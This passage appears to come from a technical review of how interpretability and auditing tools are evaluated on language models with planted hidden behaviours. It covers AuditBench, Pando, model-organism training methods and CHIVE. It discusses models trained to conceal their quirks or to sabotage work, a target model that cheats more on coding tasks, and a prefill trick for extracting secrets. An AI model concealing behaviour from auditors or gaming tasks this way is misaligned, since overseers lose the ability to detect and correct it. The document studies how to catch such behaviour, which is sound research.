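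The white-box tools were set up more restrictively. An activation oracle can answer any question about any text, but in AuditBench it answered one default question about activations from 50 fixed prompts, and the investigator couldn't change the question or the text. This was especially limiting for behaviours with a trigger. None of the white-box tools helped find the model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Assisted user sampling revealed the trigger because the test model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

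Text supplied with a tool can produce an effect that researchers might credit to the tool. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied AI auditors that invent scenarios to draw out a given behaviour from a target model. When the auditors received records of the target's past performance on a benchmark, the target cheated more on coding tasks in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But the records came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and supplying the abstract alone produced most of the increase.

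Results also depend on the investigator. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, pooling the findings of many agents raised success from 13% to 42% without any new tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help to use a tool well. A ranking of tools based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore change with a stronger model.

### Unequal development effort

A tool can also outperform others because its developers spent more time on it. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with rival tools whose pipelines, of up to four steps, other researchers had optimised by hand for each task. They asked the oracle a single question, the better of two they had tried. Its success despite less tuning is fairly good evidence for the oracle. If it had lost, either the tool or the lack of tuning could have been the reason.

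Sheshadri and colleagues did some tuning of AuditBench's white-box tools, trying 11 filter settings for sparse autoencoders, 15 for the logit lens and nine strengths for each kind of steering. They compared the settings by how often each produced evidence in a static test, because full investigations were too expensive. For steering, they also considered the quality of the replies, since stronger steering produced more evidence but less coherent replies. But the tool-to-agent gap means a good static score may not help an investigator. They tuned honesty steering this way, and it still had the lowest success rate of all.

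The researchers set aside 12 test models, covering six behaviours, for this tuning but still included them in the headline averages. All 12 had the weaker concealment training. Six were therefore among the 14 models in the only group where white-box tools helped, and one of those six was the model biased against AI regulation. With activation oracles, successes on that model rose from 1 to 14, which alone adds 5.8 points to the group's average.

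Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because white-box tools brought no gain on the 14 demonstration-trained models with weaker concealment training, even though six of them were also used for tuning. Reporting results separately for the 44 models not used for tuning would show how much tuning matters. Future studies could also give each tool the same development budget and tune it with the investigator that will use it.

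Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the *AuditBench* results show. One noted that the concealment training targeted black-box questioning, which should have favoured white-box tools, and took the white-box tools' poor results as evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another replied that the results are evidence mainly against current tools and much less against the whole class.

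A newer white-box tool supports the second view. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines on the model from the 2025 game, even though the descriptions sometimes contained false details. This result comes from a single test model, which wasn't one of AuditBench's 56.

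### Ten guesses and no penalty for errors

AuditBench's scoring rule gives full credit for one correct guess and nine wrong ones. If each guess had the same independent chance q of being right, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

A success rate of 35.5% would then require a q of only 4.3%, and 58.0% would require 8.3%. Real guesses aren't independent, but the example shows that an investigator can score high even when most of its guesses are wrong. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model would also want to know how often the investigator's first guess was correct.

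The rule also favours tools that suggest many possibilities over tools that help the investigator eliminate false ones. Every test model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows this from its instructions. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a planted behaviour in a normal model.

In a blind game at Anthropic in January 2026, a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company's work and flagged neither of the two normal models. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but researchers could measure one for each tool by adding unaltered models to AuditBench.

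## Separating what a tool reveals from what questioning reveals

An investigator with a white-box tool can usually question the model as well. Suppose a language model that advises on loans gives lower ratings to applicants from one postcode, and says so when asked. If an investigator with both an activation oracle and a chat window reports the postcode rule, the report is correct, but it doesn't show that the oracle read anything inside the model, because a direct question would have been enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

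A chat-only arm only partly controls for the effect of questioning, because a tool can still help by supplying better questions or more replies, as some tools in AuditBench may have done.

Models with planted behaviours are especially prone to this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often revealed the planted behaviour when questioned, until further training discouraged it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to conceal a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but black-box techniques did best in all three settings. One such technique was to begin the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence.

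Tools that put activations into words have a similar problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) re-examined a benchmark of questions such as which currency a country uses. Correct answers on this benchmark couldn't show that a tool had found anything in the activations beyond the text, because language models did at least as well when Li and colleagues gave them only the original text and the question. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as the better of two tools that used its activations. Another model scored 68% from the text alone, while the better tool scored 61%.

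### Car-buying models with a planted rule

Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark Pando, released in April 2026, to control how much questioning can reveal. In one of its three scenarios, a language model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no on whether to buy it. Every description covers five fields with two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five numerical fields (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). The other two scenarios involve choosing films and judging whether a request violates a policy.

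Each model follows a hidden decision tree with a depth of one to four. A tree of depth one tests a single field, such as whether the car is used. A tree of depth three tests three fields on every path, though the order and cut-offs can differ between branches. The researchers generated a random tree for each model and trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 100,000 examples of its decisions. They kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of new cases.

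They also varied what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- **Truthful explanation:** the model gives its answer and a reason that names the right fields, such as "yes, because the car is used".
- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Misleading explanation:** the model gives the right answer but takes its reason from a second tree, which shares no fields with the first.

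With 20 models for each combination of depth, explanation and scenario, there were 720 in total.

### The same ten cars for every reader

The readers are language models. For each test model, every reader receives the same ten randomly chosen inputs with that model's answers. GPT-5.1 uses them to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the test model's answers, so this is a simulatability test.

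One arm receives only the ten pairs. Each of the others also receives one kind of information about the same ten inputs. The self-explanation arm gets the model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because", and each white-box arm gets the output of a single tool. In a LessWrong post about *Pando*, one of the researchers contrasts this with AuditBench, where the tools didn't all work from the same inputs.

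In one example, the model's rule was to buy any used car, and the input was a used white BMW from 2016 priced at $37,259. The model had not learned to explain its answers, and it added nothing after "yes, because". The logit lens mostly showed versions of "yes" in the later layers. An SAE tool returned labels such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient calculation to score each field's influence on the answer, scored condition at 7.85, price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. Condition leads only narrowly for this car, but the reader also receives averages over all ten cars.

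### An upper limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. It uses five symbols:

- D is the set of inputs the reader has seen, with the model's answers.
- V is the model's explanation of its answers.
- W is the tool's output.
- X is a new input, such as another car.
- Y is the model's answer to X.

Let Acc\*(D, V) be the highest accuracy that any method of predicting Y could reach from D, V and X. Let Acc\*(D, V, W) be the highest accuracy when W is available too. Then

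0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already knows D, V and X. This quantity is zero if the tool only repeats what that person knows. The unit is the nat, and a yes/no answer as unpredictable as a coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

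If a tool supplies 0.005 nats, the limit on the gain in accuracy is √(½ × 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. A gain of this size is possible. Suppose a reader thinks yes and no are equally likely, and the tool shifts the probability of yes to 55% half the time and to 45% the other half. The tool has then supplied about 0.005 nats, and a reader who picks the likelier answer is right 55% of the time instead of 50%.

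Information doesn't always improve accuracy. If the probability of yes starts at 80% and the tool moves it to 75% or 85%, the reader gains about 0.008 nats of information but should still answer yes either way.

In the proof, an ideal reader always picks the likelier answer, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average shift in probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds that shift in terms of the information behind it.

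The limit applies to ideal readers. A real reader may gain less than the limit because it can't interpret the output, and may do worse than before if the output misleads it. It can also gain more. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could have worked out the contents anyway, but helps everyone else. Similarly, a tool that only sorted the ten cars by the field that best separated yes from no would have a limit of zero, yet it could help GPT-5.1 find the rule. A real reader's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the tool found something inside the model.

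### Results with truthful, missing and misleading explanations

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three scenarios and four depths. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of 2.0 to 2.4 points. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the answer.

| Extra information | Truthful explanation | No explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
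| Self-explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the models' self-explanations were truthful, readers given them did at least as well as readers given any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or misleading, readers given either of the two gradient-based methods were about three to five points more accurate than readers given only the ten pairs. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column.

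RelP's lead of 4.7 points without explanations is unlikely to be chance, since its 90% margin of error would be about 3.1 points if the errors in the two arms were independent. The plain gradient's lead of 2.9 points is less certain, because its margin would be about 3.2. But every reader worked on the same models, so the differences are probably more precise than these calculations suggest.

The truthful arm doesn't show whether a white-box tool adds anything to a good self-explanation, because no reader saw both RelP's scores and the self-explanation. The mathematical limit concerns the gain from having both, and measuring that gain would require another arm.

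Readers who saw misleading explanations scored only 1.9 points lower than readers who didn't, perhaps because they could check each stated reason against the ten answers. According to the LessWrong post, the models in the no-explanation arm sometimes gave relevant information when asked for a reason, although they had learned only to answer yes or no.

### How much the ten answers already reveal

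Tree voting, a further baseline, generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and lets the rest vote on each new input. It uses neither a language model nor the test model's internal activity. It scored 76.3% in the truthful arm, 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% in the misleading arm. RelP scored only 0.2 points higher than tree voting in the misleading arm.

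Tree voting has an advantage over the language models because its designers know that the rule is a tree. But its scores show that the ten answers contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so some of RelP's gain in accuracy could come from helping the reader find a pattern already present in those answers.

How well the written rules name the right fields is better evidence that RelP detects something inside the model. Zhong and colleagues measure this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, readers scored 61.6% with no tool, 73.6% with the gradient and 78.4% with RelP. They scored 68.0% with tree voting and 60 to 63% with the other white-box tools.

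Naming the fields isn't enough to predict the answers. With trees of depth four, RelP raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. Such a tree has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six unobserved, and a reader who knows all four fields would still have to guess some of the answers.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, and its final version scored 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for RelP. One successful change was adding a program that searched the ten examples for simple cut-offs in the highest-scoring fields. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better use of the examples rather than new information about the model's internals.

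### Fields that matter and fields that are merely present

Zhong and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods track the decision, while the other tools mostly track what the input is about. To test this, they calculated importance scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. For SAEs, a field's score was the activity of latents whose labels mentioned it. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that field.

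| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Further share explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, favouring rarely active latents | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE, most active latents | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For the SAE version that favours rarely active latents, labels mentioned the car's condition about 123 times per input when the rule used condition and 110 times when it didn't. They never mentioned colour in either case. A reader who sees many labels about condition therefore learns that the description mentions it, but almost nothing about whether it affects the decision.

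This account fits the logit lens and that SAE version well. It doesn't fit the SAE version in the accuracy table. The version in the table ranked latents by gradient, and its labels rarely mentioned car fields, so neither explanation accounts for its scores. This analysis didn't include circuit tracing.

The SAE scores also depend on the labels, so they can't show whether the latents themselves lack information about the rule. The researchers used SAEs from the original Gemma model and didn't retrain them on the car-buying models. The LessWrong post gives cost and fairness as the main reasons, along with a worry that training on relevant data would in effect reveal more than ten answers.

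The study used the same pipeline for every reader but didn't present every tool's output in the same way. The text accompanying the gradient and RelP scores included a hint for GPT-5.1 that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. Zhong and colleagues describe no similar hint for the logit lens or SAEs. The hint can't explain the differences in the table above, because those come directly from the tools' scores, without any reader.

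### Small models, shallow trees and ten queries

Pando's design suits gradient-based methods because each field corresponds to a few words in the input, and adding up the scores for those words ranks the fields. A tendency to flatter users doesn't correspond to particular words in the input. The LessWrong post says that the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones, for much the same reason.

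Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on such simple models are unlikely to succeed in harder audits. That inference is reasonable for audits meant to find which visible facts drive a decision, but weaker for audits that look for a hidden topic. Cywiński and colleagues' models concealed a word or a fact that could appear directly in logit lens output or an SAE label. In Pando, every field already appears in the input, so naming one gives the reader no new information.

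The results also come from a single small model and rules with at most four fields. Tools could make a difference only within a narrow range of difficulty. At depth one, readers scored 94.4% from the ten answers alone, and at depth four no method exceeded 61%. RelP's lead was largest between those depths, at about 6.5 points.

Individual results also vary considerably. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) later retrained 80 of the car models and gave the same reader RelP's output for one depth-three model on five separate runs. The reader's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it wrote a substantially different rule almost every time. A comparison based on a few models could easily lead to choosing the wrong tool, whereas each figure in the accuracy table averages results from 240 models.

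Pando's least realistic restriction is its fixed set of ten queries. With only three queries, RelP's lead grew to about ten points in the arms without truthful explanations, and it shrank as the number of queries increased. But anyone who can calculate gradients has the model's weights and can usually run more queries. An auditor could also choose those queries, for example by taking one car and changing one field at a time. If the rule depends on only one two-valued field, six queries are always enough to find it. Pando's readers couldn't choose their queries, so the benchmark can't measure how much a tool helps an auditor decide what to ask next.

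## How the training of the test models changes the results

Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's summaries helped AuditBench's investigator on one test model and hindered it on another. When an explainer's effect depends on the model, statisticians call this an interaction between explainer and model.

Explainer e's score on model f can be split into four parts:

Y(e, f) = μ + a(e) + d(f) + s(e, f)

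Here μ is the average over all explainers and models, a(e) is how far explainer e is above or below that average, d(f) is how easy model f is with any explainer, and s(e, f) is how well this explainer suits this particular model. Comparing A and B on the same model removes μ and d(f):

Y(A, f) − Y(B, f) = [ a(A) − a(B) ] + [ s(A, f) − s(B, f) ]

The first bracket is A's average advantage, which matters most to someone choosing a tool for future models. The second changes from model to model. A study of one model measures only their sum. If A is 3 points better on average, but the tested model shifts the result 8 points toward B, B wins by 5.

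When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, the second bracket may depend on how they did it.

### Three quirks and seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this with three harmless quirks. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour.) Some of their models gave false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Others favoured Italian dishes when asked about food, or brought submarines into military topics. The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways:

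- **Demonstrations:** the model learns from conversations that show the quirk, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.
- **Documents:** it learns from texts such as news articles that describe the quirk indirectly, again alone or mixed.
- **Preference pairs:** it learns to favour a response with the quirk over one without it, again alone or mixed.
- **Integrated training:** the researchers rerun a stage of the model's general training that uses preference pairs, with the quirk present in less than 2.5% of the pairs.

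The first six methods add a separate round of training to a finished model. Integrated training is meant to be closer to how an unwanted habit might arise during ordinary development.

This gave 42 test models, built from two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The researchers made another 19 by repeating some of the training with the data reordered or regenerated, for a total of 61. They then made 96 more by distillation, which trains a new model on responses written by a "teacher" model that already has the quirk.

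### Matching how often the quirk appears

A model that mentions submarines in four out of five replies on military topics will usually be easier to catch than one that does so in one out of five. If the first model had been trained on documents and the second on demonstrations, a tool's greater success on the first wouldn't show that training on documents leaves clearer traces inside a model.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all seven versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. On OLMo, the average rates were 28% for the cake advice, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines, up from 3%, 3% and 21% before training. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one. The versions needed very different amounts of data to reach similar rates. For submarines, 368 preference pairs had about the same effect as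 3,040 training examples that mixed demonstrations with unrelated conversations.

AuditBench had no such control, so its document-trained models may have been easier to audit partly because they showed their behaviours more strongly. Comparisons between tools on the same models are still fair, but it is hard to tell why a tool did better on some models than on others.

Models matched on a single number can also differ in ways that number doesn't measure. For example, two models can mention submarines equally often, one in a passing clause and the other for three paragraphs. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect such differences remain after matching.

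### Why one group was left out

The researchers also checked whether the quirks were obvious without any white-box tool. A language model read the test models' replies to prompts on unrelated subjects, such as requests for a bedtime story, and guessed what was unusual about each model. It rarely got close, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents.

Those models mentioned submarines in 1% or 2% of their replies to general prompts, depending on whether the training data were mixed. The average for the models in the main results was 0.14%. The reader saw 120 replies at a time. If the same rates apply to these prompts, the chance that at least one reply reveals the quirk is about 91% at a rate of 2% (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) and about 15% at a rate of 0.14%.

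Szablewski and colleagues left these models out of their main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and the models distilled from them. This avoids the elicitation confounder that Pando was built to control. But it also means the main results include no submarine model trained on documents, even though a real unwanted habit might well show up in unrelated replies.

### How much the explainers' success varied

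The main experiments used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. The researchers used model diffing, which meant giving each tool the difference between the test model's activations and those of an earlier version without the quirk.

The table shows the logit lens results for OLMo. A judge who knew the quirk picked out the words related to it from the 100 most probable, and the score is their combined probability. Each figure is the highest score across three layers.

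| Training method | Cake advice | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | excluded |
| Documents alone | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

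For submarines, the score was 20 times as high with demonstrations alone as with integrated training, although the model trained on demonstrations showed the quirk slightly less often (75% versus 81%). Training on documents gave the highest scores for cake advice and some of the lowest for Italian food.

Many of the small values may be noise. To estimate a noise floor, the researchers had the judge for one quirk score models with a different quirk. Integrated training ranks first for Italian food with 2.4%, but that value comes from a layer where, according to the paper's appendix, results for that quirk were at or below the noise floor.

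Activation oracles and steering gave a somewhat more consistent picture, with integrated training at or near the bottom for every quirk and both base models. Most other trends failed to generalise:

- The ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes with the base model.
- Regenerating the submarine data made the quirk harder to find and changed the ranking, even though the models showed it about as often.
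- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had found that adding even a little unrelated data made planted behaviours harder to detect. With an equal amount of unrelated data, Szablewski and colleagues found that the oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four.

Reordering the training data made little difference to the results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers tested this only on the cake models, where the tools found little even with the original order.

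The four tools' scores are in different units, so we can't use them to tell which tool is best. They can still reveal an interaction between tool and test model, because if the models differed only in overall difficulty, every tool would score lowest on the same ones. The scores for activation oracles with and without access to the earlier version of the model do share the same units. The oracles' accuracy was roughly the same for all the Italian-food models without that access but varied widely with it, so how much the earlier version helps depends on how the researchers trained the test model.

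### Distilled models were harder to read

Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models distilled from trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. For the distilled models, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned from preference pairs.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on documents and demonstrations leaves a trace because they are written in a style unlike the model's own. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary responses, so it may not inherit the trace. If so, a model should also be hard to interpret when its teacher had no special training and was only instructed to show the quirk. Such models were among the easier distilled models to interpret. However, their teachers showed the quirk in as many as 12.5%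 of unrelated replies, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

### Damage to a model's general abilities

Training can also change a test model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues took 80 of Pando's car-buying models, all from the arm without explanations, and planted the same rules again using preference pairs. Both versions followed their rule at least 95% of the time. The table shows averages for each version and for the base model, Gemma 2.

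| | Base model | Original Pando models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.6% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| Chat quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Judge can tell its reasoning from the base model's | 50% | 77% | 55% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the last row, 50% means the judge was guessing. The original training did little harm to the models' knowledge but made their chat worse and their written reasoning easy to recognise.

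Wang and colleagues then reran Pando's test on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The changes in knowledge and chat quality, together with a fourth measure based on activations, accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's accuracy changed, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained (p = .0002).

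In one example, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand. After retraining, the word "BMW" rose from an average rank of about 23 to 8 in the logit lens output for cars that the model rejected because of their brand. With the original model, the reader produced a rule based only on price in four of five runs, and was right about 56% of the time. With the retrained model, it found both brand and price in four of five runs, and was right 74 to 77% of the time in those runs.

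With RelP, better chat quality was associated with lower accuracy, although the overall result was not statistically significant after correction for testing nine methods. If both patterns are real, retraining the test models could change which method performs best.

### Why the correlations don't establish a cause

Among the original Pando models, every reader that used a language model did better on models with higher MMLU scores, including the reader that saw only ten inputs and answers. The model's general knowledge couldn't have affected that reader, because the answers followed the rule regardless of the model's MMLU score.

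Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to how simple some of the rules were. Some trees have branches that lead to the same answer, so a tree of depth three may depend on only one field. Simple rules like these are easier to guess, and planting them does less damage. When they controlled for how well a single field could predict the answers, the correlations disappeared.

Comparing two versions of the same model removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all. When a rule is simple, there is little damage to repair and little room for readers to improve, so the two changes could be correlated. But this should affect most tools alike, and only the logit lens showed a robust association.

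Wang and colleagues also measured 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. Within each quirk, models with higher MMLU scores had clearer logit lens output without model diffing, with a rank correlation of +0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). The corresponding correlations were +0.61 for chat quality and +0.58 for natural reasoning. With diffing, the MMLU correlation was only +0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative.

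The +0.76 correlation may reflect the training method rather than general ability, because models trained on preference pairs usually had both higher MMLU scores and clearer logit lens output than models trained on demonstrations or documents. The differences in output between models would also rarely help an auditor, since quirk-related words always received less than 0.1% of the probability in Szablewski and colleagues' measurements without diffing.

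The direction of the relationship can also change with the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained medical models with biases about patients' gender, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40), but more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (+0.49). Each of three white-box tools helped an AI auditor do better on the race-biased models, but honesty steering lowered its score on the age-biased models by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

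One way to reduce the damage is to average a trained model's weights with those of its base model:

W = (1 − q) × W(base) + q × W(trained)

In one age-biased model, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before while other abilities moved back towards the base model's. Below about 0.6, the bias became too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. Lowering q makes the test model more like an ordinary one, but a tool may still perform differently on it than on other models.

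### Leaked training data can favour a tool

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, reports a different kind of damage. Some of AuditBench's document-trained models brought up a fictional AI system from their training documents, even in reply to unrelated prompts. References to it or its fictional developer appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. One of AuditBench's developers replied that these models were built on the base model Qwen, while the benchmark's main results used Llama.

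In the same discussion, a team of independent researchers described a tool that exploits such leaks. It generates many responses and picks those to which the test model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. The team reported that an auditor with this tool found 73% of AuditBench's planted behaviours, more than with any other tool evaluated. They warned that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not leak like this. A tool could therefore rank first on AuditBench because of how the test models were trained, yet fail on the models that auditors care about most.

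### One test model or twenty

Suppose A beats B by 6 points on one test model, and the limited number of trials gives that result a standard error of 2 points. Suppose also that A's true advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of 8. If researchers test M models with the same precision, the standard error of A's average advantage is

√( (8² + 2²) ÷ M )

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The last row assumes that the average over twenty models is also 6.

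| What the researchers estimate | Models tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's advantage on the tested model | 1 | 6 ± 3.9 |
| A's average advantage across models | 1 | 6 ± 16.2 |
| A's average advantage across models | 20 | 6 ± 3.6 |

The single-model study is good evidence that A is better on that model, but it doesn't show which explainer is better on average across models. Running four times as many trials on that model would halve the error of 2 points but narrow the interval for the average only from ±16.2 to ±15.8. Spreading the original number of trials over twenty models would make each model's result much noisier, but it would narrow the interval to about ±5.3.

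Researchers with only one model couldn't calculate the ±16.2 interval. They could estimate the 2-point error from repeated trials, but estimating the 8-point spread between models requires at least two models, and preferably many more. Even with twenty models, the estimate of the spread is uncertain, which widens the last interval to about ±3.9.

Even if we know A's average advantage over B, we also can't be sure which method will be better on the next model. If A's advantage is normally distributed across models with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8, B will be better on about 23% of them.

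### Crossing explainers, models and readers

In a crossed design, researchers run every explainer on every model. If they instead tested explainer A on twenty models and explainer B on another twenty, differences in model difficulty would no longer cancel out. A standard deviation of 20 points in difficulty would alone give the comparison a margin of error of about ±12 points.

Readers need the same treatment, because an explainer may suit some readers better than others. Suppose A's advantage also varies between readers with a standard deviation of 6. With M models and R readers, the squared standard error is approximately

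8² ÷ M + 6² ÷ R + trial error

With three readers, the second term is 12, so the margin can't fall below about ±6.8 no matter how many models the researchers add. Running one AI investigator hundreds of times reduces the trial error but leaves R at 1. A mixed-effects model, a type of regression that treats models and readers as random samples, can estimate these sources of variation separately.

Related models also count for less than independent ones. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, come in groups of four with the same behaviour. If A's advantages on models with the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is

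56 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 22

Szablewski and colleagues' 61 models cover only three quirks and two base models, so they provide much less evidence about new quirks than 61 models with different quirks would.

### Which models the test models represent

These calculations treat the test models as a random sample of all models with hidden behaviours, but researchers build them with whatever methods they have. Twenty models trained on documents could give a margin of ±3.6 that would apply only to document-trained models. The error for other models might be far larger.

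*On Model Organisms* asks researchers to be clear about what they are studying: language models in general, the effects of a particular intervention, or models with a particular property. For studies of models with a particular property, Arcadia Alignment recommends choosing test models by purpose. To test a safeguard, researchers might want models that show the behaviour as strongly as possible, so that the result is a cautious estimate. To learn how a behaviour arises, they need models that could plausibly result from ordinary development.

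An auditor choosing between explainers needs test models that resemble the ones to be audited, and it is rarely clear which training method produces the closest match. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several methods, including distillation and integrated training, and matching how often the behaviour appears. This would at least show whether the ranking of explainers depends on the training method. They don't consider integrated training fully realistic because it changes only one late stage of development, and they expect behaviours that enter a model earlier to be harder to detect.

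## Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, the way they plant it can change which explainer looks best. Testing explainers on behaviour from ordinary training avoids this, but then nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers can instead edit the prompt, run the model again and measure how much the behaviour changes. Readers of the explanations have to predict that change.

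*Would this change your answer?*, released in August 2026, automates this with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(r × max) + min

Here r is a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and floor rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. After an AI agent renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, without changing the rest of the code, only 1 of 30 responses contained it. The original parameter names had apparently caused the mistakes.

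### From edited prompts to true and false claims

CHIVE starts with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question to detect it. An agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, a separate model applies the same question to 30 new responses, so the rates of the behaviour are comparable.

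The agent also writes an explanation of the behaviour, but the researchers don't use it as the answer key because many of these explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Instead, they use the measured results to label claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true.

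The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect. With 30 responses in each batch, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never produce a 50-point change. However, the test leaves out moderate effects, which may be harder to predict.

False claims are plausible because they come from edits that the agent selected as worth testing. The model that describes each edit isn't shown the result, so the wording can't reveal the label. The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. Removing these claims and balancing the labels reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The researchers' conclusions were the same on the full set.

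The claims may still favour readers who have only the transcript. Each claim began as a hypothesis that a language model generated from prompts and responses, so the claims leave out causes that nobody would suspect from that text.

### Tools that read the model without changing it

The reader is another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It receives the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In one arm it has nothing else, and in each of the others it can also use one tool up to five times. This is a counterfactual simulation test like Hase and Bansal's, with an AI reader in place of students.

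Readers may not edit the prompt or change the model's activations, because renaming the parameters and running Gemma again would give them the label, and changing the activations could come close to doing the same. This rules out steering, so the study doesn't show whether steering would help.

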